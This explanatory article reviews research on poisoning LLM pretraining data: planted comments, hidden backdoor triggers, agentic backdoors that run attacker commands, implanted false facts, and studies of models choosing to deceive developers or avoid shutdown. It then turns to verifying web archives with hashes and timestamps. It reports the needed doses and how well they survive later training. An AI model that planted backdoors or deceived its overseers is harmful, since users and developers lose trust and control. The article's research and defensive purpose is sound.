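The attack is likely to be smaller than it sounds when Graf and colleagues compare its 0.13% of documents with Wikipedia's 0.067%. The 0.13% is a share of the pages in the crawl, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished corpus. Reaching 0.13% would also mean commenting on every page in the crawl that has a comment section, about 70 million pages in a release of 2.1 billion. And a planted comment adds only a few dozen words to a page somebody else wrote, while a Wikipedia article is a whole document.

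The estimate depends on *Olmo 3*'s filters, and commercial developers may use different crawlers and filters. The researchers suspect that languages with little text online would be easier to target, because each comment would make up a larger share of a model's training data. They did not test this, but Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern on Wikipedia.

### Why advertisements fail

The same analysis shows that buying advertisements does not work as a way to insert text into other people's pages before they are copied. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages from Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty containers that a script fills when a reader opens the page. Another 0.15% were image banners, and the researchers could not classify the remaining 6.9%.

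A crawler that runs scripts would collect hardly any more text from advertisers. The researchers revisited 10,000 of the pages with one, and most of the advertising slots filled. But 76% of the slots held a frame from another site, whose contents stay separate from the page's own text. Only 5.6% added text to the page itself, and none of that text came from an advertiser. About two-thirds was topic suggestions that Google shows when no advertisement is available, and the rest was stray program code.

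These results cover only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles and other advertisements that the publisher handles itself. If the dye works paid the *Courier* to publish an article about its clean record, the text would normally be part of the page, and a crawler would collect it like any other article.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this removes poisoned text. They planted four kinds of text in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page one paragraph at a time in the style of Wikipedia.

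| Planted text | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |
| A harmful answer that follows a secret trigger word | The trigger word | 6.7% |
| Random characters that follow a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

Attacks that depend on an exact string of characters mostly failed, because a paraphrase changes the string. In the second row, the harmful answers survived in 70% of pages, but without the trigger word an attacker could no longer choose when the model would produce them. Ordinary claims in fluent sentences survived about two-thirds of the time. If a developer rewrote every page, the chance that such a claim is included would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%. Rewriting is therefore a fairly good defence against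 hidden triggers but a weak one against a false claim about who polluted a river.

### The effect on small models

The researchers trained models on text from the *Olmo 3* corpus to test whether planted comments change a model. The largest had 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They added short question-and-answer texts that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they wrote 60 texts, used 40 in training and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer that favoured the promoted company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

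A model trained without the planted text preferred the promoted company 52.5% of the time, close to chance. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text changed this rate in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, before and after the researchers trained it to follow instructions using data that contained no planted text.

| Planted share of training tokens | Change before instruction training | Change after |
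|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction training, even the lowest dose had a clear effect, and raising the dose from 0.01% to 0.1% added almost nothing. After instruction training, most of the effect was gone. With only 20 test texts for each pair of companies, a remaining difference of two or three points could be chance, especially since the highest dose had a smaller effect than the middle one.

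Instruction training reduced the effect most in the largest models. At the highest dose, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, which has 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in the two largest. This trend is encouraging, but results from five small models are not enough to conclude that it holds for commercial models, which are many times larger. The test can also miss a preference that remains in a model.

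The format of the planted text made little difference before instruction training. The figures in the table come from text laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognise. Plain text without labels had nearly the same effect on the 1.3-billion-parameter model before that training (+18.2 points) but none afterwards (−0.3). Text marked only with "Q" and "A" kept about as much of its effect (+2.2) as the chat format.

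The doses in this experiment are much larger than 250 documents. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens. If a planted comment is about 50 tokens long, the lowest dose is about 10,000 comments in the training data and the highest is about a million. At HALFLIFE's survival rates, an attacker would have to post roughly 260,000 comments to reach the lowest dose and 26 million for the highest.

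*Olmo 3*'s main training stage used 5.93 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as many. To reach a share of 0.001%, an attacker would need about 1.2 million surviving comments and would have to post about 30 million, which would mean commenting on about two-fifths of the pages with comment sections in a typical crawl release. The attack is practical against a large model only if its effect depends on the number of planted texts rather than on their share of the training data.

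## How much a changed record changes the model

To change a model, an attacker may need to poison either a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents. A share of 0.1%, which several experiments have used, would be about 5.9 billion tokens of *Olmo 3*'s main training stage. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger corpus doesn't protect the model and gives the attacker more places to plant them. Researchers' findings on which of the two is needed differ for hidden triggers, false facts and general slants.

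### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is a phrase that makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains it. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained an ordinary passage, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish.

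The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. Text is noticeably broken when perplexity rises by 50, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. The table shows this as a share of each of four training sets. The figure for Llama 3 comes from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025).

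| Training data | Tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest model in the experiment | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Largest model in the experiment | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| *Olmo 3*, main stage | 5.93 trillion | 0.000007% |
| Llama 3 | 15 trillion | 0.000003% |

The last two rows depend on the pattern continuing beyond the sizes tested. *Olmo 3*'s training data is about 23 times as large as the largest set in the experiment.

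It is plausible that this kind of attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, because the trigger appears almost nowhere else and clean text therefore does little to counteract them. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on their share of the text.

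The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not apply to readers' comments. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments Graf and colleagues planted were closer to 50. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments to match the experiment. At HALFLIFE's survival rates, the attacker would have to post roughly 210,000 comments instead of 6,300.

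Searching a corpus for the unwanted response may not reveal an attack. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) used less than 0.005% of the training tokens to teach models a secret response that appeared nowhere in the training data. They proposed the method as a way for dataset owners to prove that somebody had trained on their data.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive the training that turns a model into a chatbot, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues had already run a similar test in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to train them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

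| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger | Result after later training |
|---|---|---|
| Producing gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the text of the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Persisted |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase |
| Favouring one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | Persisted |

Compliance with harmful requests is the only one of these behaviours that later training directly opposes, which may explain why that attack failed. The researchers also suggest that their models were too weak to learn this behaviour properly.

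They repeated the gibberish attack at lower doses, and it persisted at 0.001% of the training data. That is about a million tokens, fairly close to the 420,000 that sufficed in the later experiment. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reproduced the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks in a model trained on 210 billion tokens, about twice as many as in the original study.

Zhang and colleagues argue that poisoning 0.1% of the training data is practical because an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of the *OLMo* training data they sampled from. Those edits would make up more than 0.25% of that data. However, nobody could make well-timed edits to that much of Wikipedia at once. Their experiment is better evidence of the effect of poisoning 0.1% of the data than of how easily an attacker could do it.

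A newer study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tested a more dangerous behaviour in models trained to work as agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining corpus so that an agent would run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, then put the models through three further stages of training on only clean data. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command.

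The attack succeeded on 13.1% of tasks for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion when the trigger could occur in an ordinary request. When the trigger was a rare string, it succeeded on only 10.5% of tasks, even in the largest model. Documents that described the behaviour as a fact worked much better than sample conversations, so a filter that looks for planted conversations would miss the more effective documents.

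In single training runs with the rare string, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time when the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the corpus and 1.4% of the time when they used 2,500 poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents, containing roughly the same total number of tokens. A small, fixed amount of poisoned text can make a model produce gibberish, but it has a far weaker effect when the behaviour is complex and has to persist through full training.

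Later clean training can weaken a planted behaviour or strengthen it. Souly and colleagues' language switch faded slowly as the model trained on more clean text. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a dormant behaviour that grew stronger when training rewarded correct answers. The researchers planted that behaviour during fine-tuning (training after pretraining), so it is unclear whether one planted through poisoned web pages would also grow stronger.

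### False facts

A false fact usually has to compete with other text on its subject, so planting one may take more documents than planting a trigger. After all its later training, Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model output the false claim that Texas was smaller than California. But the researchers had used about 100 million tokens to promote 50 products and 50 false facts, or about a million tokens for each product or fact if they divided the text evenly.

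Experiments on already pretrained models suggest similar amounts. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a model typically begins to treat a false fact as true after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. Implausible claims need more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 40 false facts. The model's acceptance rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. These models were trained on the false documents late and in concentrated form, which probably made the facts easier to implant than they would be through a web crawl.

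Unlike the effect of a trigger, memorisation of inserted text weakens as the corpus grows. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus remembered less. When the inserted text appeared only in the first quarter of training, the model had forgotten it by the end. The model remembered more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when it appeared throughout.

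A model can learn details about obscure people from a few copies of a text. When a biography had appeared 16 times in the smaller corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model could supply a missing detail almost every time if it was given the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the name. Of the material tested in the experiments, these biographies are the most similar to a claim about the Aldmere dye works, which few other pages mention.

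Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* that small models may learn almost nothing from a source that makes up less than a critical share of their training text. They mixed ordinary web text with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When the biographies made up 20% of the text, a model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. Above a somewhat higher share, the model learned them quickly.

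The researchers attribute this to a small model's limited capacity, which training uses for whatever reduces the model's errors most. The critical share falls as models grow, so this effect protects large models less. Models also learned more when the researchers used fewer biographies and repeated each one more often. A campaign to promote one claim would similarly repeat it many times.

### What a false fact does to other answers

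Most of these experiments test a false fact by asking about it directly, which can misrepresent its effects. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 statements of each of several false facts, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. In direct tests, the models favoured the false capital 95.8–100% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' yes-or-no answers in a game where a fixed rule chose one of eight capitals. The rule chose the false capital only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than after equivalent training on true statements.

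The researchers also used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, which falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After training on the posts, models mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers included the number 183, so an auditor who searched for it would have missed the other eight.

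More training on unrelated text did not remove the false capitals, but training on the correct ones largely restored the direct answers. The effect of this correction on the game depended on how the researchers had introduced the error. When false statements had replaced the true ones, accuracy after correction was 10.8%, slightly below chance, compared with 88.4% for models that received the same correction but had never seen the false statements. When the false statements had appeared beside the true ones, accuracy was 82.7%. This second result is more relevant to the web, which usually contains both versions of a disputed fact. Both results come from a few runs of one model.

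### General slants and text about AI

Many statements can together slant a model even if none of them is false. The product preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted at a dose of 0.1% survived later training. Graf and colleagues used similar and lower doses, and most of the preferences they planted disappeared during instruction training, especially in their larger models. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to triggers, so model size may affect slants and triggers differently. Waight and colleagues produced a strong slant with 6,400 Chinese state news articles, but they added those articles at the end of training.

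Someone might also want to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the damage approximately follows

Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. C and a vary with the size of the model and how far its training has progressed. Because the formula depends on the share, an attacker who wanted to do the same damage to a similar model trained on more text would have to produce more nonsense.

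Training text about AI can affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. They gave each version thousands of scenarios in which an AI system had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. For some scenarios, they had added training documents about AI systems in similar situations.

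| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus 1% about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the favourable text survived later training. When the researchers also instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the favourable text made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The effect of the unfavourable text was less lasting, and after later training the model trained with it made fewer harmful choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train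 away, but they found that some other ways of adding such text did have a lasting effect.

These results come from choices between two written options, which may not predict what a model does when it can act. The amount of added text was also very large, about 5.5 billion tokens. One percent of *Olmo 3*'s main stage would be 59 billion tokens. A developer could add that much, but an outsider would struggle to get it through a crawl. Adding the text only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this without restarting pretraining.

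### What a model misses when text is missing

Researchers have also removed a subject from the training data to see what a model fails to learn. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They replaced the removed text so that all the models trained on 550 billion tokens.

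The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject, but the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The missing knowledge was also substantially harder to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens about the subject. Protections that developers add after pretraining often fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

The researchers removed this text deliberately and for a good reason, but a model would lack the same knowledge if the text had disappeared by accident. Most opt-outs cause much smaller gaps. A newspaper that blocks crawlers removes its own articles but not other people's writing on the same subjects. The missing *Courier* report also covers only a single fact, and experiments on false facts suggest that a developer who knew it was missing could teach it to a model later with a few thousand documents.

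When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would, the filtered models could use it for that answer. A chatbot with live search could therefore describe the Aldmere leak without having learned about it in training, if it found the *Courier*'s report.

If the chatbot found the dye works' press release instead, it might repeat the denial. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes a test of systems that search for sources and write reports. The systems never reached the researchers' false conclusions without misleading documents, but with a single such document they reached them 54.7% of the time on average. Adding up to four more never raised the average above 61.0%. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social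 media. Repeating the claims of the less credible sources could reverse this preference.

### From one generation of models to the next

A model can forget text that appears only early in its training, but its successor is trained from scratch on a stored corpus that may still contain the text. Tice et al. and O'Brien et al. both trained their models on DCLM, so any false claim that passed DCLM's filters was available to both projects.

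Developers also add text written by earlier models to training data. Tice and colleagues had several models, including GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and two from the Olmo 3 family, write about 11 billion tokens of documents about AI. These models had learned from older data, so they could pass on its errors along with the intended lessons. Crawlers also collect pages that people made with AI.

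A claim that people have stopped repeating might persist in what models write but fade with each generation of models. Suppose 30% of pages about the Aldmere leak repeat the dye works' denial, and people then stop repeating it. Suppose also that models write 24% of new pages, the share on which Visokay and colleagues found text that AI had written or edited. If models repeat the denial as often as it occurred in their training data, it will appear on 0.24 × 30% = 7.2% of the new pages. If the next models learn only from those pages, it will appear on 0.24 × 7.2% = 1.7% of the pages that follow.

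Keeping old crawl releases slows this decline. In a corpus with equal numbers of old and new pages, the denial would appear on 18.6% of pages about the leak ((30% + 7.2%)/2). A model may also repeat a claim more consistently than the claim appears in its training data. If every model-written page included the denial, it would appear on 24% of new pages in each generation, even though people no longer made the claim. None of these experiments followed a claim from one model's output into another model's training, so the real rates are unknown.

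Models are less likely to learn errors that differ from one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes training models on problems that each appeared once with the correct answer and once with a random error. A model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct answer 59.0% of the time, while smaller ones did no better than chance. According to the paper, this preference could fail when the errors are consistent with one another. Models trained on conflicting texts also tend to favour newspapers and scientific reports, and *Formality is Favored* (2024) suggests this is because such sources usually agree with the rest of the data. Models could favour a false claim for the same reason if many apparently independent sites repeat it.

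Paraphrased copies of a claim may get past duplicate filters, and Wei and colleagues found that they can also make facts easier for a model to recall. At high levels of repetition, their larger model was better at supplying details about a person from the name alone when it had been trained on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies.

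## Proving that an archived copy has not changed

Developers may train on text that a crawler collected years earlier, and the original page has often disappeared by then. Suppose that in 2027 the dye works' lawyers claim somebody forged the *Courier*'s report in a crawl release from 2021. The newspaper has closed, so nobody can check the original. Anyone defending the stored copy needs evidence that dates from 2021 or soon after and that the copy's holder could not have altered since.

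### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The digests in Common Crawl's records are hashes. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

If a librarian wrote down the hash of a crawl file in 2021, anyone with the file can compute the hash again in 2027 and compare the two. A match shows that the file is identical, but a mismatch doesn't show whether a comma or the whole report changed. The librarian must keep the hash where a forger can't reach it, because someone who can edit a file can usually also replace a hash stored inside it.

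### A hash tree for four pages

A list of hashes for three billion pages would take 96 gigabytes. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, summarises the list in a single hash. The example below has four pages and uses a toy hash function that produces two-digit numbers. The function combines two hashes by multiplying the first by 7, adding the second and keeping the last two digits.

| Item | Calculation | Hash |
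|---|---|---|
| *Courier*'s report | | 17 |
| Dye works' press release | | 42 |
| Town council's notice | | 29 |
| Gardening blog | | 63 |
| Report and press release | 7 × 17 + 42 = 161 | 61 |
| Notice and blog | 7 × 29 + 63 = 266 | 66 |
| Root of the tree | 7 × 61 + 66 = 493 | 93 |

The crawl's operator publishes only the root, 93. To prove that the *Courier*'s report was in the crawl, somebody supplies the report and the numbers 42 and 66. A checker hashes the report to get 17, combines it with 42 to get 61, and combines that with 66 to get 93. The checker doesn't need the other three pages. If somebody had altered the report so that its hash became 18, the same steps would give 68 and then 42 instead of 93.

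A forger could easily find a false page that produced 93. SHA-256 has about 10^77 possible values, which makes such a search hopeless.

Each doubling of the number of pages adds one hash to the proof. A proof for one page in a crawl of three billion pages takes up to 32 hashes, because three billion lies between 2^31 (about 2.1 billion) and 2^32 (about 4.3 billion). At 32 bytes each, 32 hashes take up 1,024 bytes, or one kilobyte. A proof for a page in the October 2026 release, which Common Crawl puts at 2.16 billion pages, would also take up to 32 hashes.

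If the operator sorted the pages by address before building the tree, it could also prove that a page was absent by showing that the entries that would come just before and after it were next to each other. Publishers had no such proof when their searches of Common Crawl's index returned "no captures".

### Timestamps and signatures

The root helps only if people can tell when it was published. A trusted timestamp is a record, kept by someone other than the file's owner, that a hash existed at a certain time. Several services use the blockchain of the digital currency Bitcoin, a public list of transactions of which many computers keep identical copies. *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages* (Aturban, Nelson and Weigle, 2017) describes one of these services, OriginStamp, which hashes a file in the user's browser so that the file stays private. Once a day, OriginStamp combines all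 the hashes it has received into one and places the result in a Bitcoin transaction. Changing that transaction later would take more computing power than the whole network has.

A digital signature shows who vouches for a file. The signer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's hash to compute the signature, and anyone can check it with the public key.

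| Method | What a successful check shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed | Who hashed it, and when |
| Hash tree | The page was among those summarised by the root | Whether the root is genuine |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by a certain date | Who made it, and whether its contents are true |
| Digital signature | Someone with the private key signed this exact file | When they signed it, and whether they were honest |

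A timestamp from March 2021 would refute the claim that somebody forged the *Courier*'s report in 2026. It would not show that the dye works leaked anything, that the newspaper wrote the text, or that its server sent the crawler the same page it sent readers. A forger could also timestamp several contradictory versions of a page and later present only the convenient one.

These methods become unreliable if the cryptography behind them is broken. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so archivists cannot tell whether the findings affect any signatures or hashes they use. The companies said that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. Three days earlier, the National Security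 Agency had urged operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum methods faster (Otto, 2026).

If a signature method were broken, anyone could forge a capture that appeared to have a valid signature from 2021. An archive can protect its existing signatures by timestamping them with a secure method before that happens. The timestamp would then show that a signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

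### Why hashing a replayed page fails

Most people can see only an archive's replay of a page, so researchers have tried hashing the replay. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle tested this with a demonstration archive they built, "Michael's Evil Wayback". They changed the carbon dioxide level on its copy of a NASA page from 406.31 to 270.31 parts per million, which changed the hash of the page's HTML and exposed the edit. When they altered a graph instead, the hash of the HTML stayed the same because the graph was a separate image file. The hash did change when they included every image and script in the calculation.

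Including everything creates the opposite problem. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (2023), Aturban, Klein and colleagues downloaded 16,627 snapshots from 17 public archives 39 times each between November 2017 and January 2019. For each download, they used a hash tree to compute a single hash covering the page and its embedded files. They left out the archives' own banners and used unaltered versions of the pages where they could.

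| Hashes over 39 downloads | Snapshots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The same every time | 1,920 | 11.55% |
| Between 2 and 38 different hashes | 12,037 | 72.39% |
| A different hash every time | 2,670 | 16.06% |

About 40% of the snapshots already had a different hash at the second download, two days after the study began. The researchers do not report any tampering. In one case, a script on a snapshot of a US government wildlife site chose at random between pictures of a mountain, a tiger and an eagle. Opening a snapshot can also change it. In another case, the Internet Archive lacked an image when the researchers first opened a snapshot, but their request prompted the archive to fetch the image from the live web, and it was there the next day.

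Other changes came from temporary faults, new replay software and archives that moved to different addresses. A security service in front of one archive rewrote email addresses differently on each visit, so every page containing one had a new hash each time. For about four years, the Wayback Machine could not properly replay captures of CNN's home page from November 2016 onwards. The upgrade that fixed this would have invalidated any earlier hash.

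An archive could make its snapshots more stable by removing scripts, but many pages would then look wrong. The archive with the most unchanging snapshots in the study had saved few scripts, and its pages replayed poorly. A check that flags seven pages in eight is of little use for finding a forged headline, and Aturban and colleagues conclude that, at scale, the constant changes can be impossible to distinguish from malicious ones.

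### Hashing the stored file

A WARC file does not change when somebody opens a snapshot, so an ordinary hash works well on it. Hashing the file is also the better check for training data, since most large open corpora start from stored files rather than replayed pages.

For web archives, the main obstacle is that general-purpose archives such as the Internet Archive don't let the public download their WARC files, and Aturban and colleagues think they probably never will. A single snapshot may also draw on many files. In *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages*, Nelson (2018) counted 201 images, 19 scripts and three style sheets on an archived NASA page. Together with the page itself, these could be in as many as 224 different WARC files.

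The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its WARC files and of individual captures, but a reader can't match these to a replayed page because replay rewrites the page's links. Two captures with identical text can also have different hashes if the crawlers received the page in different compression formats.

The published hashes of WARC files use MD5 and SHA-1, older functions for which researchers have constructed pairs of different files with the same hash. This technique would not help the dye works replace the *Courier*'s existing page, because the replacement would have to match a hash that was already fixed. A dishonest publisher could prepare two versions of its own page with the same hash in advance, but would still need access to the archive's storage to swap them.

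Common Crawl's files are easier to check because anyone can download them. A university that downloaded part of the 2021 release at the time can compare the hash of its copy with the hash of the copy online today. In 2024, Common Crawl and the company Constellation Network announced a partnership on data integrity. In an update the following April, Common Crawl (2025) said it expected to publish hashes of its data on a blockchain later that year. It doesn't appear to have announced the result.

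### Publishing hashes outside the archive

If an archive publishes its own hashes, the archive or an intruder could change a page and its hash together. In 2018, the television presenter Joy-Ann Reid said that someone had added fabricated posts either to her old blog or to the Internet Archive's copies of it. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. A hash kept since the capture by someone outside the archive would have strengthened the archive's case, but it could not have shown whether an intruder had altered the blog before the archive captured it.

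*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposes two ways to spread hashes across several archives. In the Atomic scheme, a program downloads a snapshot's unaltered HTML and computes its MD5 and SHA-256 hashes. It writes the hashes, the snapshot's address and the date into a file called a manifest. A server publishes the manifest at an address that contains the manifest's own hash, so anyone can tell if the manifest has changed. Several archives then save copies of the manifest. Anyone can check the snapshot later by computing its hashes again and comparing them with those in every copy of the manifest they can find, even if the server that published the manifest has closed.

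The Block scheme puts many manifests into one file, called a block, and adds the hash of the previous block. If somebody edited an old block, its hash would no longer match the one recorded in the next block. The researchers tested both schemes on 1,000 Internet Archive snapshots, with 100 manifests in each block.

| | Atomic | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Archives that stored the hashes | 4 | 2 |
| Files to store for 1,000 snapshots | 4,000 | 20 |
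| Average time to check one snapshot | 6.65 seconds | 1.49 seconds |

All 1,000 snapshots passed. Most snapshots failed in the later study, but the two results are consistent because the schemes in this test hashed only the HTML. They ignored images and scripts, so they would have missed the altered NASA graph. The test also included no deliberately altered snapshots. Some of the snapshots dated from 1996, and a manifest made in 2018 can't show whether they changed in the 22 years before.

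The schemes also depend on archives that don't coordinate with one another. Of the four archives used, WebCite flagged the researchers' network address as suspicious after 100 requests, and Perma.cc had to raise its free limit of ten pages a month for them. Editors later caught a third, archive.today, changing its own snapshots. If archive.today had altered a manifest, the copies in the other archives would have exposed the change.

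In 2023, Aturban and colleagues described the projects that store hashes in blockchains or other archives as proofs of concept that had not been widely adopted.

### Independent copies and repair

A hash can show that a file has changed, but restoring the original requires another copy. LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") is a preservation system from Stanford University Libraries. Libraries in a LOCKSS network each keep the same material on their own computers, and the system checks the copies against one another and repairs damaged ones.

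*Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* explains how the checks work. Typically every three months, a library's computer invites a random sample of the others that hold the same material to vote. It sends each voter a new random number. The voter computes a hash from this number and its own copy, so it can't reuse a hash it saved earlier. The first computer then compares the votes with its own copy. If a large majority of the votes disagree with it, such as 80%, it treats its copy as damaged and repairs it from one of the voters that disagreed. CLOCKSS, an archive of scholarly publications, runs these polls on whole units of content instead of single files.

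LOCKSS avoids long-lived private keys because a library would have to keep them secret for decades and could not safely copy or repair them. Libraries vote on the correct version instead, so an attacker has to corrupt most of the copies rather than steal one key. But a vote can restore only the majority's version, so it would not detect a false page that every library had received from the publisher.

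The attacks on the Internet Archive in October 2024 showed the danger of relying on one organisation. Attackers stole login records, defaced the site and flooded it with traffic, and the archive took its services offline for several days. The Wayback Machine was read-only when it first came back, so nobody could save new pages there. Brewster Kahle, the archive's founder, said the stored data had not been corrupted. Nothing suggests otherwise, but outsiders could not check most snapshots because they had neither the WARC files nor independently kept hashes.

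Separate archives can serve as a rough substitute for a LOCKSS network if they are run independently. Archive-It is a service of the Internet Archive, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a national library. Two archives' copies of an article often have different hashes even when the wording is the same, so a person may have to compare the text.

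### Signed captures and content credentials

An encrypted web connection lets a crawler check that it has reached the *Courier*'s real server, but the crawler can't prove this to anyone else. Both sides hold the key that authenticates the page, so the crawler's operator could have made up the text. Only a signature from the newspaper would show that it had published the text.

The more common approach is for whoever makes the capture to sign it. WACZ, a newer format that packages WARC files with an index, can include a list of the files' hashes, which the capturing organisation can sign and timestamp. Anyone checking the signature can then detect later changes and see who is responsible for the capture, but cannot tell whether the operator altered the page before signing. Some tools for saving individual pages support such signatures, but neither Common Crawl nor the Internet Archive appears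 to sign its captures routinely.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that develops standards for signed statements about where a file came from. Publishers can attach these statements, called content credentials, to a picture or video, along with a record of how they edited it. Some cameras and image generators already attach content credentials.

Content credentials are much less established for the kind of text that goes into a pretraining corpus, and there seem to be no published figures on how many web pages have them. Data curation would also usually remove them, since extraction programs keep a page's words and discard attached files. SFO Museum's *Asserting claims* (2026) shows how tentative adoption can be. The museum, at San Francisco's airport, began signing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent items in its collection) so that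 people could check whether the data had changed after download. It had earlier written of C2PA on its blog, "I really want to believe", and it described its signing tools as exploratory and experimental.

### Captures that nobody timestamped

Web archives hold material captured since the 1990s, which can no longer be timestamped on the day of capture. An archive can still hash everything it holds today and publish the root of the hash tree. Anyone who kept the root could then detect later changes. The timestamping itself would take little work, because one root covers any number of captures. Even with a trillion captures, proving that one of them is covered by the root would take only 40 hashes, or 1,280 bytes. Most of the work would be in reading and hashing the stored data.

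In 2017, the developer Peter Todd announced timestamps for the books, films, songs and programs in the Internet Archive's collections, according to a passage that Nelson quotes. Todd hoped to extend them to website snapshots later.

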